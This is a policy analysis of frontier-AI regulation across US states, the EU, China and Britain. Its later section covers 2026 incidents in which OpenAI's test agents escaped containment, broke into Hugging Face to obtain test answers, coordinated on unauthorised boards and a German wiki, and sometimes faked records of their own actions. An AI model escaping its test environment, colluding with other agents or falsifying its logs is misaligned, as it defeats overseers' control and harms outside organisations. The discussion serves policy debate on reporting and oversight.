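California State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 combined several of the heavier measures. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol and keep the ability to shut a model down completely. From January 2026, they would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year, according to the bill digest on LegiPlex, and the attorney general could have demanded the unredacted audit report. PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill* reported that OpenAI told Wiener the bill would limit innovation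 and that the federal government should handle the issue. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it targeted models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used for anything risky, and could therefore give the public false confidence about smaller models.

Newsom also asked a group of academics for advice, which they gave in June 2025 in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). They took no position on any bill but recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers publish information and other people check it. Their main tools were disclosure, whistleblower protection, third-party evaluation and reports of harm after release. Drawing on the early history of the internet, they argued that the first design choices constrain later ones, so a state should assess risks before a technology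 settles. They counted simulations and historical cases as evidence alongside harms that had already happened, which makes it harder to justify waiting for a disaster.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, contained three of those four tools. An earlier version also required large developers to hire an auditor each year to check whether they followed their own safety protocols, but legislators removed this requirement, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The rest of the bill largely wrote the companies' voluntary commitments into law, according to the Office of Sen. Scott Wiener. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

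SB 1047 probably helped SB 53, because its veto led to the expert report, and the governor who had commissioned that report had a reason to sign a bill that followed it. SB 1047 may also have made SB 53 look moderate, though a year is a long gap for a door-in-the-face effect. But it left behind the organised opposition that Leicht described. Even without an earlier bill, the companies' voluntary commitments would have made a disclosure law easier to pass.

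After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, its supporters still got a law, but it came a year later and was much weaker. SB 1047 would have required audits of frontier developers starting in January 2026. The first annual audits that any state requires of them are now due in 2028, in Illinois, and none of the three state frontier laws requires developers to have a way to shut a model down.

### New York, Illinois and the annual audit

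New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California had a law. That version required audits and would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to replace much of it with California's text. New York added a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. According to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026), negotiators removed the audit requirement after months of talks in which industry had heavy influence. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) instead reports that New York kept a single audit for each developer, when it first becomes large enough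 for the law to cover it.

SB 53 may have weakened the New York law. By December, Hochul and the companies could point to a milder law that another large state had just enacted. The net effect is uncertain, because without SB 53 she might have vetoed the bill, as Newsom had vetoed SB 1047. Still, a mild first law can become the standard for later ones, even where legislators have already passed a stricter bill.

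Illinois went further than California or New York. Its law, SB 315, borrows many of its core duties from theirs, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). It also requires an independent audit every year, which neither of the other laws does, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes. The bill passed the House unanimously and the Senate with only five votes against, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

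Illinois's SB 315 requires developers to report incidents to both the state emergency agency and the attorney general within 72 hours, or within 24 if lives are at imminent risk, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). California requires a report to only one agency and normally allows much more time. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that whistleblower protection and disclosures to the state begin in January 2027, and that published frameworks and audits begin a year later.

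The auditor may see anything the audit reasonably requires. In its report, the auditor must say whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain any material departures, assess the developer's internal controls and disclose conflicts of interest. State officials can read the whole report, and the public gets a summary.

Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that the next step after checking compliance would be for outsiders to judge whether a model is ready for release. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights says that several companies' frameworks are too vague to audit, because they say only that the company "may" ask outsiders for advice.

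Trade groups complained that Illinois was requiring audits before there were certified auditors, agreed methods or national standards. Khan confirmed the shortage. The law's defenders reply that auditors have about 18 months to prepare, and that a requirement with a fixed date will give firms a reason to start offering audits. The delayed start in effect let Illinois enact the measure while it had the votes. It is not known whether the auditors will be ready, and if they aren't, the companies will have a good argument for postponement.

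### California's attempt to prepare the auditors first

California legislators had by then removed audit provisions from four AI bills, including SB 53. To explain why, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection turned to a letter from business groups, who wrote that the audit profession for AI was "virtually non-existent" and that auditors needed credentials, duties of confidentiality and legal responsibility for misconduct. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit and by what standard. Two laws that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 are meant to remove that obstacle. This approach is close to the one Pahle and colleagues recommend for climate policy.

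AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits covered by the law, and they must not have a financial or business interest in the company they examine, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An earlier version would have opened the register in January 2027. State officials expected the 2025 version to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). That is several times the estimated cost of enforcing SB 53, even though AB 1405 doesn't require any AI company to have an audit.

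SB 813 covers assessors who judge whether an AI system is safe, not only whether it complies with the law. The June draft would have set up a seven-member commission to write two tiers of standards, one for minimum compliance and one for developers that do substantially better. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about medicine, finance, infrastructure and every other field that uses AI. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, mentions no commission in its summary of the signed law. It describes a voluntary scheme under an existing state agency, with working groups to help identify standards. McNerney, the bill's author, says the law carries out one of the expert report's main recommendations, so the report seems to have influenced laws in two successive years.

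| Law | Signed | When duties begin | What it added | What it lost on the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | September 2025 | January 2026 | Published frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Annual audit |
| RAISE Act, New York | December 2025 | January 2027 | 72-hour reports; a supervisory office | Annual audit; ban on releasing models with unreasonable risks |
| SB 315, Illinois | July 2026 | January 2027; frameworks and audits in January 2028 | Annual audit; reports to two authorities | The audit survived |
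| SB 813, California | September 2026 | January 2027 | Voluntary scheme for independent assessors | Standards commission |
| AB 1405, California | September 2026 | January 2029 | Register and independence rules for auditors | January 2027 start |

Illinois has therefore required audits before there is a register of auditors, while California is creating a register without yet requiring audits. Illinois audits will begin up to a year before California has to open its register, so the first auditors will work without it. Those audits may be poor, and California may build a register for audits that it never requires. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that she saw the California laws as a first step towards more required audits.

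Developing standards may not win over the opponents of state audit requirements. TechNet, a technology trade group, objected to the Illinois audits because there were no national standards or certification. It then opposed SB 813, which would help to produce standards, because another state scheme would add to the patchwork. Both objections are consistent with wanting a single national system, but a state that addresses the lack of standards can still face the same opposition.

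California moved faster on companion chatbots. In 2025 it passed SB 243, which requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to tell minors that they are talking to an AI (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119*, 2026). Legislators had dropped an audit clause from that bill too. SB 1119 became law on 10 September 2026 (CalMatters, *SB 1119*, 2026), and it does require independent audits. The Senate had passed it 39 to 0. SB 243 may have helped it pass, but protecting children is also much more popular than regulating frontier models, and lawsuits over teenagers' deaths had kept the subject in the news.

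### One broad act in the European Union

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, mainly to regulate AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, credit and policing. After ChatGPT appeared, legislators added duties for general-purpose models. The act entered into force in August 2024, but its provisions apply in stages:

- February 2025: bans on a few practices, such as social scoring
- August 2025: duties on developers of general-purpose models
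- August 2026: the Commission's power to fine those developers
- August 2026, later postponed: most rules for high-risk uses

Legislators had voted for everything at once, so support for the later stages did not depend on how the early ones went. Each stage still depended on what was ready. The bans needed only definitions, but the duties on models needed a code of practice, which experts finished about three weeks before the duties began. The high-risk rules needed technical standards, which the European standards bodies were late in producing.

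In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the act's high-risk duties. The resulting law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before those duties were due to begin, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed them to December 2027 for sensitive uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Although the Omnibus was meant to lighten the act, legislators also used it to add a ban, effective December 2026, on AI systems that produce intimate images without consent or sexual images of children.

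Including the duties on models in a wider act seems to have saved them. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy wanted self-regulation for model developers, but a few weeks later they accepted binding duties as part of the whole act. A separate law on models seems unlikely to have passed then, and even less likely to have passed in 2025, when European leaders were worried about growth and American pressure. In 2022 the Commission had proposed a separate directive on liability for harm from AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

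The package also had a drawback. Companies needed more time for the high-risk rules, which gave the EU a reason to reopen the whole act, and every reopening puts the other parts at some risk. A law limited to frontier models would have been much less exposed to disputes about high-risk uses such as recruitment software.

The act has another weakness in incident reporting, because it defines a serious incident by harm that has occurred, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers of models that the EU considers to carry systemic risk, normally those trained with more than 10^25 operations, must report these incidents without undue delay, and the code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The act also exempts research and testing before a model is on the market, so it is unclear how far the duty reaches a model that only its developer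 uses. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* cites a comparison of the European and Californian rules that found no duty to report near misses and no way to combine related incidents that are too small to report on their own. The EU can change the code quite easily, but it would have to amend the act to change its definition of a serious incident.

### A filing system in China

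China began in March 2022 by requiring companies whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion to file details of the algorithms, including a security self-assessment, with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The agency's rules on deepfakes and other synthetic media, in force from January 2023, used the same filing system, as did its interim rules on generative AI, in force from August 2023. The generative AI rules also required a security assessment for services that could influence public opinion.

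Of the cases here, China's has the clearest link between one step and the next, because its later rules refer to the earlier filing system by name. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argued in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023) that each rule gave officials tools and experience for the next. The filing system also became stronger with use. For public chatbots, it now works much like a licence, since a company that cannot complete the filing cannot safely launch. Meanwhile, the government included a comprehensive AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not in its plan for 2025.

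Little of the politics carries over to the United States. The Chinese agency could issue each rule without a vote in a legislature, and much of what it checks is whether a chatbot's answers are politically acceptable. The administrative design is more useful. If Congress passed a registration requirement, it could have the office collect the facts needed to use a later evaluation or shutdown power, and refer to the same registry in the later law. But China's record would give American companies good reason to treat registration as the start of licensing.

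### A testing institute in Britain

Britain built expertise before imposing any duties. In March 2023 its government published a policy paper that relied on existing regulators, and later that year it set up a taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute in November. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, tests models that developers voluntarily let it access. Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models. It has not introduced a bill, and the government's AI update of September 2026 did not list one.

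Unlike the American reporting duty, the institute has survived a change of government, and it has produced information that few other public bodies could. In July 2026 it published an account of 19 times that AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people during its tests. If Parliament passed a law on frontier models, officials would already have an evaluator.

But nearly three years of testing have not led to a law. The institute may have made one seem less urgent, because ministers can say that somebody is checking the models. Other causes are at least as plausible, including the government's hopes for investment and its wish not to quarrel with the Trump administration. A short window doesn't explain the delay well, because Labour has had a large Commons majority since July 2024. Britain's experience is evidence against the belief that a capable evaluator will create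 demand for its own legal powers. Building one early may still be worthwhile, because the institute would be just as useful if a law came later for some other reason.

### What twenty jurisdictions have adopted

Britain's pattern is common. The August 2026 mapping covers the EU and 19 countries that have no frontier developer, so it leaves out the United States and China. It records provisions in four areas: assessing severe risks, evaluating or verifying models, prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. Most of these governments have chosen measures on similar subjects. Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions had provisions in at least three areas, and 11 had them in all four.

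Only 22% of these provisions are in binding law, and the others are in documents such as guidance and national strategies. Outside the EU, the researchers found no binding duty on a model developer to have its model evaluated. They also found that prohibitions covered how people use an AI system nearly four times as often as what it can do, so officials usually have to wait for harm before they can enforce them.

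Almost no evaluation body had the power to act on its findings. Four in five of all the bodies involved had mandates older than general-purpose AI, so governments mostly extended the work of existing regulators. Those regulators supervise banks, online platforms and other businesses that use AI, so most binding duties fall on these businesses instead of on AI developers. Many of these countries have come close to the arrangement that can backfire in Laufer and colleagues' model, probably because the developers are abroad and hard to reach.

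*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* is a snapshot, so it cannot show how often guidance later becomes law. It also leaves out defence and companies' voluntary commitments, and a count of provisions gives major and minor duties equal weight. The results could change soon, because Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in the sample, and Brazil and Chile are ahead of several richer countries in writing legislation.

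### Why audits passed in 2026 after failing in 2024 and 2025

American state laws have grown stronger, first requiring disclosure and then audits, but legislators did not come up with annual audits after seeing disclosure fail. California's SB 1047 included them in 2024, and Bommasani and colleagues noted in June 2025 that Illinois and New York were both considering bills that required them. It remains to be explained why Illinois accepted annual audits in 2026 after California and New York had rejected them.

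Illinois legislators can't have learned much from SB 53 in operation. The law's duties began in January 2026, and the legislators voted in late May. California's incident reports are confidential, and the state's first public summary is not due until January 2027. So legislators in Illinois couldn't have known what the reports contained, or whether companies were breaking their promises in ways an auditor would have caught. They could see only that developers had published frameworks and kept doing business in California, which may have calmed fears that a similar law would drive companies away.

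The state laws are similar mostly because states copied from each other, and federal drafters have since copied from the states. Copying saves legislators work and leaves companies with fewer differences to deal with. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that the three state laws amount to a national standard in practice, and Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states have about 40% of the American AI market.

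The EU's rules may have made the first of these laws easier to pass, because a company that has already written a safety framework for the EU has less reason to fight a California law requiring one. In August 2025, shortly after the EU's duties on models began, OpenAI's Chris Lehane wrote to Newsom in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), asking California to accept companies' commitments under the European code or a federal agreement in place of separate state requirements. But copying cannot explain the audit requirement in Illinois, the part of its law that it did not take from an existing American law.

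Rising capability fits the timing better. In March 2024, Anthropic wanted to try out third-party testing before deciding on the standards. In June 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the risks were "clearly here". The company then proposed requiring developers to engage an independent evaluator within six months of a law's enactment. The evaluator would have access to their most capable models and be free to publish criticism. In September, Lehane (2026) endorsed four more California bills, including SB 813 and AB 1405, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He said that OpenAI had previously declined to back some of them and had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities.

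AI capabilities alone cannot explain what governments did, because every government faced the same models. In the same months, Illinois required audits, the EU postponed its high-risk rules, and Britain passed no AI law.

The companies' interests had also changed. Because of the laws in California and New York, developers would have to publish frameworks and report incidents whatever Illinois did, so a matching law there would require little more of them. An OpenAI representative told Illinois senators in April 2026 that aligned state laws could help create a national direction. Lehane calls this "reverse federalism", in which states agree on common rules that Congress later adopts. On this account, SB 53 helped cause SB 315 by changing what the companies wanted. This is the best evidence of policy feedback from AI law, but it explains the companies' support for the shared duties better than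 their support for the audit, which was an extra cost.

Company statements are weak evidence of motive. Lehane now lists SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the laws OpenAI has supported. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a political group that announced in November 2025 that it would campaign against Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the New York Assembly. A company may also endorse a bill because it expects the bill to pass anyway. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois audit while the trade groups fought it, and legislators have less to fear from voting for a duty when the companies facing it say they can accept it.

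Rising capability and the companies' change of position therefore explain the audit requirement better than experience with the earlier laws. For Congress, this weakens the case for passing a light law and waiting for its results to build support for the next one. Illinois legislators had kept a bill with an audit clause ready since 2025 and passed it when the opposition weakened. The next test may come in Massachusetts, where legislators are considering a frontier bill with independent audits that OpenAI supports. If they pass it before California publishes its first summary of incidents, they too will have acted without seeing the results of incident reporting.

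## What the incidents of 2026 moved and what they did not

California's duty to report serious AI incidents had been in force for six and a half months when AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The following months therefore tested a light first measure on a real case. Those months also show how governments and companies react to a focusing event, and how much of that reaction they had already prepared.

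### The incidents

On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said that its own agents were responsible. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI had been testing how well two of its models, one of them unreleased, could carry out cyberattacks. The agents got out of a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face to take the test answers. The breach injured nobody and did little financial damage, which mattered legally.

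Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published an independent review on 26 August. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and that about 700 had joined the attack, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*.

Other cases soon came to light. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs, apparently because of OpenAI's disclosure, and found three incidents in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. Meta disclosed similar incidents. In September, four outside researchers showed that thousands of agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had used a German developer wiki as a noticeboard between 11 May and 2 July. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026)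 reports that the researchers counted 14,666 edits.

### What followed, and how soon

The table counts days from Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July. A minus sign means that the action came first.

| Date in 2026 | Days | Action | Type | In preparation before 16 July? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | -44 | Executive order asks developers for early access to their models | Executive action | Yes |
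| June | Before | Administration restricts Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asks OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 | Executive action | Yes |
| 6 July | -10 | Illinois enacts annual audits | State law | Yes |
| 23 July | 7 | House refers the FRONTIER Act to committees | Federal bill | Yes, from a June draft |
| 23 July | 7 | Lieu and Moran introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | Federal bill | Unclear |
| 2 August | 17 | European Commission gains powers to enforce duties on model developers | Regulation | Yes, since 2024 |
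| 10 August | 25 | California Assembly committee holds a hearing on the breach | Investigation | No |
| 18 August | 33 | OpenAI says it has slowed some training | Company pause | No |
| 1 September | 47 | Commission confirms formal requests for information to more than 30 AI providers | Investigation | Powers only |
| By 9 September | 55 at most | California's attorney general announces an investigation | Investigation | No |
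| Week of 7 September | About 55 | Senator Josh Hawley opens an investigation | Investigation | No |
| By 9 September | 55 at most | California's legislature passes its two bills on assessors and auditors, which become law in September | State law | Yes |
| By 25 September | 71 at most | OpenAI pauses training of its latest models | Company pause | No |
| 29 September | 75 | Six companies sign a White House accord | Voluntary accord | Unclear |
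| 19 November | 126 | Trahan publishes a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act | Federal bill | In part |

The strongest government actions in the table came before the breach. The executive order came two days before the House draft of 4 June, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. In the order, the administration asked for early access to models so that officials could oversee them. Its restrictions on releases went further, and ARI described them as "a de facto frontier AI licensing scheme". Illinois had also made audits compulsory without an incident of this kind to prompt it.

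Most of the legislation that followed was also under way by July. The House draft already required large developers to report critical safety incidents, and California's legislature had been working on its two bills since 2025. Lieu and Moran may have written theirs in a few days, but that speed suggests they already had at least an outline.

The new responses came mainly from companies and investigators. OpenAI tightened containment and monitoring and slowed some training, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*. AP reported a further pause in September, after more incidents. A company can take such steps within days because it needs no one else's approval, but it can also reverse them whenever it likes.

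The White House accord has the same weakness. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised to adopt internal controls, hire an outside auditor and set up a board committee. Having accepted an audit in principle, they may find it harder to call a compulsory one unworkable. But the accord is voluntary and no law enforces it, and it could give legislators a reason to think the problem is under control.

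Congress investigated and debated but did not vote. On 15 September ten members from both parties, including Obernolte, Trahan and Lieu, asked House leaders to take up AI safeguards immediately, noting that committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan bills. Speaker Johnson instead cancelled that Thursday's votes, so the House began its election recess a day early, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reports. By 1 December, 138 days after the disclosure, neither the FRONTIER Act nor the AI Kill Switch Act had reached the floor.

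### Whether existing duties covered the incidents

Three American states had passed laws requiring frontier developers to report incidents, but only California's was in force in July. At the Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that California's law also did not cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta or the use of the German wiki.

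Arnold and Llerena show why. All three states define a critical safety incident in the same way, with four categories. Three of them require actual harm, such as bodily injury, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Under the remaining category, a developer must report a model that deceives it, but only if all of these conditions hold:

- the model uses deception to get around the developer's controls or monitoring
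- this happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour
- the way it happens shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

In July, Arnold and Llerena thought that a lawyer could argue over each condition, and that the increase in catastrophic risk would be the hardest to show. The evidence of deception later became stronger when METR and Redwood found that agents had successfully faked records of their own actions, though on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. But Snow had given the state's answer 16 days before their review appeared. A developer must know a good deal about an incident to tell whether the law requires a report, yet the report is meant to help officials find out much of the same information.

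Legislators had chosen this narrow definition. According to the California Assembly analysis, amendments to SB 53 limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. These changes may have made the bill easier to pass, but they also left California with a reporting duty that did not require a report in its first serious test.

Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53 for addressing demonstrated risks and leaving hypothetical harms alone. But the breach actually happened, and the law still did not cover it. A law can apply to very few companies, as SB 53 does, and still require them to report many kinds of incident. That would preserve most of what Reason values.

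State Senator Scott Wiener believes that SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. He may be right, because the bill would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt. But officials would still have had to decide whether this breach increased that risk, which is also the hardest question under SB 53.

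The European Union's reporting duty is broader, but lawyers disagree about whether it applied. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach, though developers might not have to report future incidents. Specialists cited by Hardwareluxx think the AI Act did not apply, because it exempts research and testing. A Commission official told Euronews that the Act can apply when a model escapes from a test and affects the European market.

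It is also unclear how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesman confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security problem, the RubyGems incident. The EU's AI Office knew about the incident anyway and was in contact with the company.

### How the authorities found out

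The public learned of the July breach from its victim, Hugging Face. If Hugging Face had not noticed the intruder or had kept quiet, OpenAI might still have disclosed the breach, but no American AI law clearly required it to.

European officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them privately about the first incidents before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The companies knew that the Commission would gain its enforcement powers on 2 August, which may have encouraged them to cooperate. It is unknown whether OpenAI reported the German wiki incident before researchers published their findings. The Commission confirmed on 7 September, after the findings had appeared, that it had a report from OpenAI, but its spokesman would not say when the report had arrived.

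Most of the detail about the July breach came from METR and Redwood, which could investigate only what OpenAI allowed. Mission Local reports that the company limited them to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregularities in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. Members of Congress asked OpenAI for key records and got little.

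The July events therefore show a weakness in the reporting law that existed, but they are weaker evidence against reporting duties in general. The FRONTIER Act's version would probably have covered the breach. But developers cannot report what they have not noticed, however well the law defines an incident. OpenAI did not know for about a week that its model had hacked Hugging Face. Agents used the German wiki for more than seven weeks, and Anthropic found its three incidents only when it went looking. A 72-hour deadline that runs from discovery would not have sped up any of these discoveries. A reporting duty therefore needs a monitoring duty as well, because otherwise a careless developer will have fewer incidents to report than a careful one.

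OpenAI's public disclosure also seems to have prompted Anthropic's review, which revealed three more incidents. If OpenAI had instead reported confidentially to California's emergency office, Anthropic might not have looked. A reporting law could keep sensitive details confidential but let officials quickly warn other developers about the type of failure.

A duty on developers would also not cover some testers. LawAI notes that Britain's AI Security Institute also announced serious failures to contain agents. The institute is a government body, so a law that binds only companies would not apply to its tests.

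### What people asked for afterwards

Before the breach, LawAI already favoured reporting duties, and afterwards it asked for more. At an event on 24 August, its managing director of US policy, Mackenzie Arnold, called for mandatory reporting "with the ability to investigate serious incidents", more information on how companies use unreleased models, and a government ready to respond.

The argument for powers to investigate is that incident reports leave out important details. California requires little beyond a date and a short description. Arnold and Llerena list details that such a report would not include, such as how hard the test environment was to escape, whether the instructions had pushed the models towards cheating, whether OpenAI had seen similar behaviour before, and how quickly it had warned those affected. Officials can't put every such question on a form in advance because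 they won't know what matters until something has gone wrong.

To limit the burden on companies, Arnold and Llerena would accept a brief notice during an emergency and a full report later. They also warn that if the duty is tied to reports on a company's own risk assessments, with no minimum standard for those assessments, the company could avoid reporting by testing less. The voluntary system also discourages disclosure, because a company that discloses an incident attracts more scrutiny than one that stays silent.

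*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends SB 53 as a first step that will produce evidence for later policy. But it also recommends ensuring that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. On this view, the July gap is a reason to repair the law, and its other parts, such as published frameworks, can keep producing evidence in the meantime.

On 22 August, OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* overstates the change by calling it a complete reversal. The bill OpenAI opposed in 2024 was SB 1047, and Diario TI points out that the company's 2025 letter to Newsom did not mention SB 53 by name.

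On 9 September Lehane called for mandatory national safety rules and urged Congress to act before it adjourned. OpenAI had already proposed federal incident reporting in its June blueprint. The main addition was a duty to notify any organisation whose security a model had breached during development or testing, if the model had materially accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or confidential information. The wording closely fits the July breach. The duty would have made little difference to Hugging Face, which found the intruder itself, but it could help a victim that had noticed nothing. The notice would go to the victim, however, and Lehane did not say which other incidents companies should report to the federal government.

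Lehane argued that waiting too long was now a greater risk than taking an imperfect first step. This argument helps any bill that is ready, including a weak one. OpenAI also wanted the rules to cover only the few laboratories with the most capable models. None of the four California bills it endorsed that day dealt with reporting incidents at frontier developers.

President Trump, by contrast, opposed new restrictions. On 14 September he dismissed fears about AI as a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail it needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He argued that the government already had enough criminal and regulatory authority, and that restrictions could help China. The day before, Speaker Johnson had said that Congress was "obviously less qualified" than the companies to write the rules, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*.

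But Trump's administration had restricted the release of frontier models only three months earlier. He seems to object less to intervention than to a law that would require it or set conditions on it. He might therefore be less opposed to a bill that gives his officials discretion to stop a model than to one that imposes permanent duties on developers, though nobody has tested this.

### The elections and the new caucus

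The November elections changed the politics more than any incident had. Democrats gained seats in the Senate and, according to Lau and colleagues, won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173. The Democrats promised to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, asked the incoming Congress for measures including mandatory incident reporting, authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, and liability rules.

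It is harder to say what voters wanted. In an NBC exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. The question asked about AI and data centres together, so voters angry about electricity bills and voters afraid of rogue agents could have given the same answer. One tally found 41 local ballot measures to restrict data centres in ten states, with voters opposing the industry in all but one of them. Candidates in Ohio and Texas had made data centres central to their campaigns.

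CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, but not the most important issue. Most voters thought that AI does more harm than good, and these voters tended to oppose a data centre nearby. This distrust may help a safety bill, but a new member could satisfy many of these voters by limiting construction, without ever mentioning incident reporting. Leicht had warned of this problem before the incidents and advised safety advocates to build their measures into bills on subjects voters already care about, because negotiators may drop a separate frontier policy when it gets in the way.

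Sixteen days after the election, Representatives Whitesides, Beyer and Moran announced an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus*, 2026). Seven of the 26 founding members are Republicans, which Smalley (*Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, 2026) considers notable because the White House opposes regulation. The founders cited the breaches by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as reasons for acting.

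After a serious incident, the caucus plans to bring together developers, independent experts and officials to brief members and work on solutions. This could save time, because members would know whom to call. But a caucus is an informal group that cannot send bills to the floor or issue subpoenas, so it will depend on companies choosing to attend. A bill also needs four Republican votes in the Senate, where these seven members have no vote.

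### Why one window cannot prove cause

Several things that could have changed policy happened in the same five months. Models became much more capable, AI companies' leaders grew more worried, communities fought over data centres, and control of Congress changed. The effect of more capable models is hard to separate from that of the incidents, because a break-in by an AI agent is itself evidence of what the agent can do. Lehane attributed OpenAI's new support for some of the California bills to the recent jump in capabilities. The dates are also consistent with a less charitable explanation, that the company expected regulation after the breach and wanted to influence it.

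Leicht's forecast is a rough baseline for judging the effect of these incidents, because he made it in early 2026, before any of them happened. He expected deadlock until the midterms and a short window afterwards. He also thought the president would probably sign whatever Congress passed, because a veto would hurt Vice President Vance's chances in 2028. Congress did remain deadlocked, despite incidents that Leicht had not foreseen. If it passes a law in 2027, that alone won't show that the Hugging Face breach made the difference, because Leicht had predicted an opening without it.

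The chip limits in the defence bill got the last approval they needed 35 days after the spy scandal over Nvidia's chief executive broke, while the breach by a rogue AI had produced no comparable agreement in 140 days. This difference in timing doesn't show that the scandal moved Congress more than the breach did, because the chip limits also benefited from earlier committee work and from being part of a large bill.

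The content of the proposals is better evidence of the incidents' influence than their timing is. OpenAI's proposed duty to notify victims covers almost exactly what its agents did. The ten House members relied on figures from the METR and Redwood review, and Trahan's November outline expanded incident reporting. Each is at least plausibly connected to the summer's events. So far the incidents seem to have changed what people propose more than whether Congress votes.

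The harm was also milder than in most focusing events. One technology company lost time and money in the Hugging Face breach, and few voters would have noticed any effect on their lives. Congress might respond very differently if AI agents shut down a hospital.
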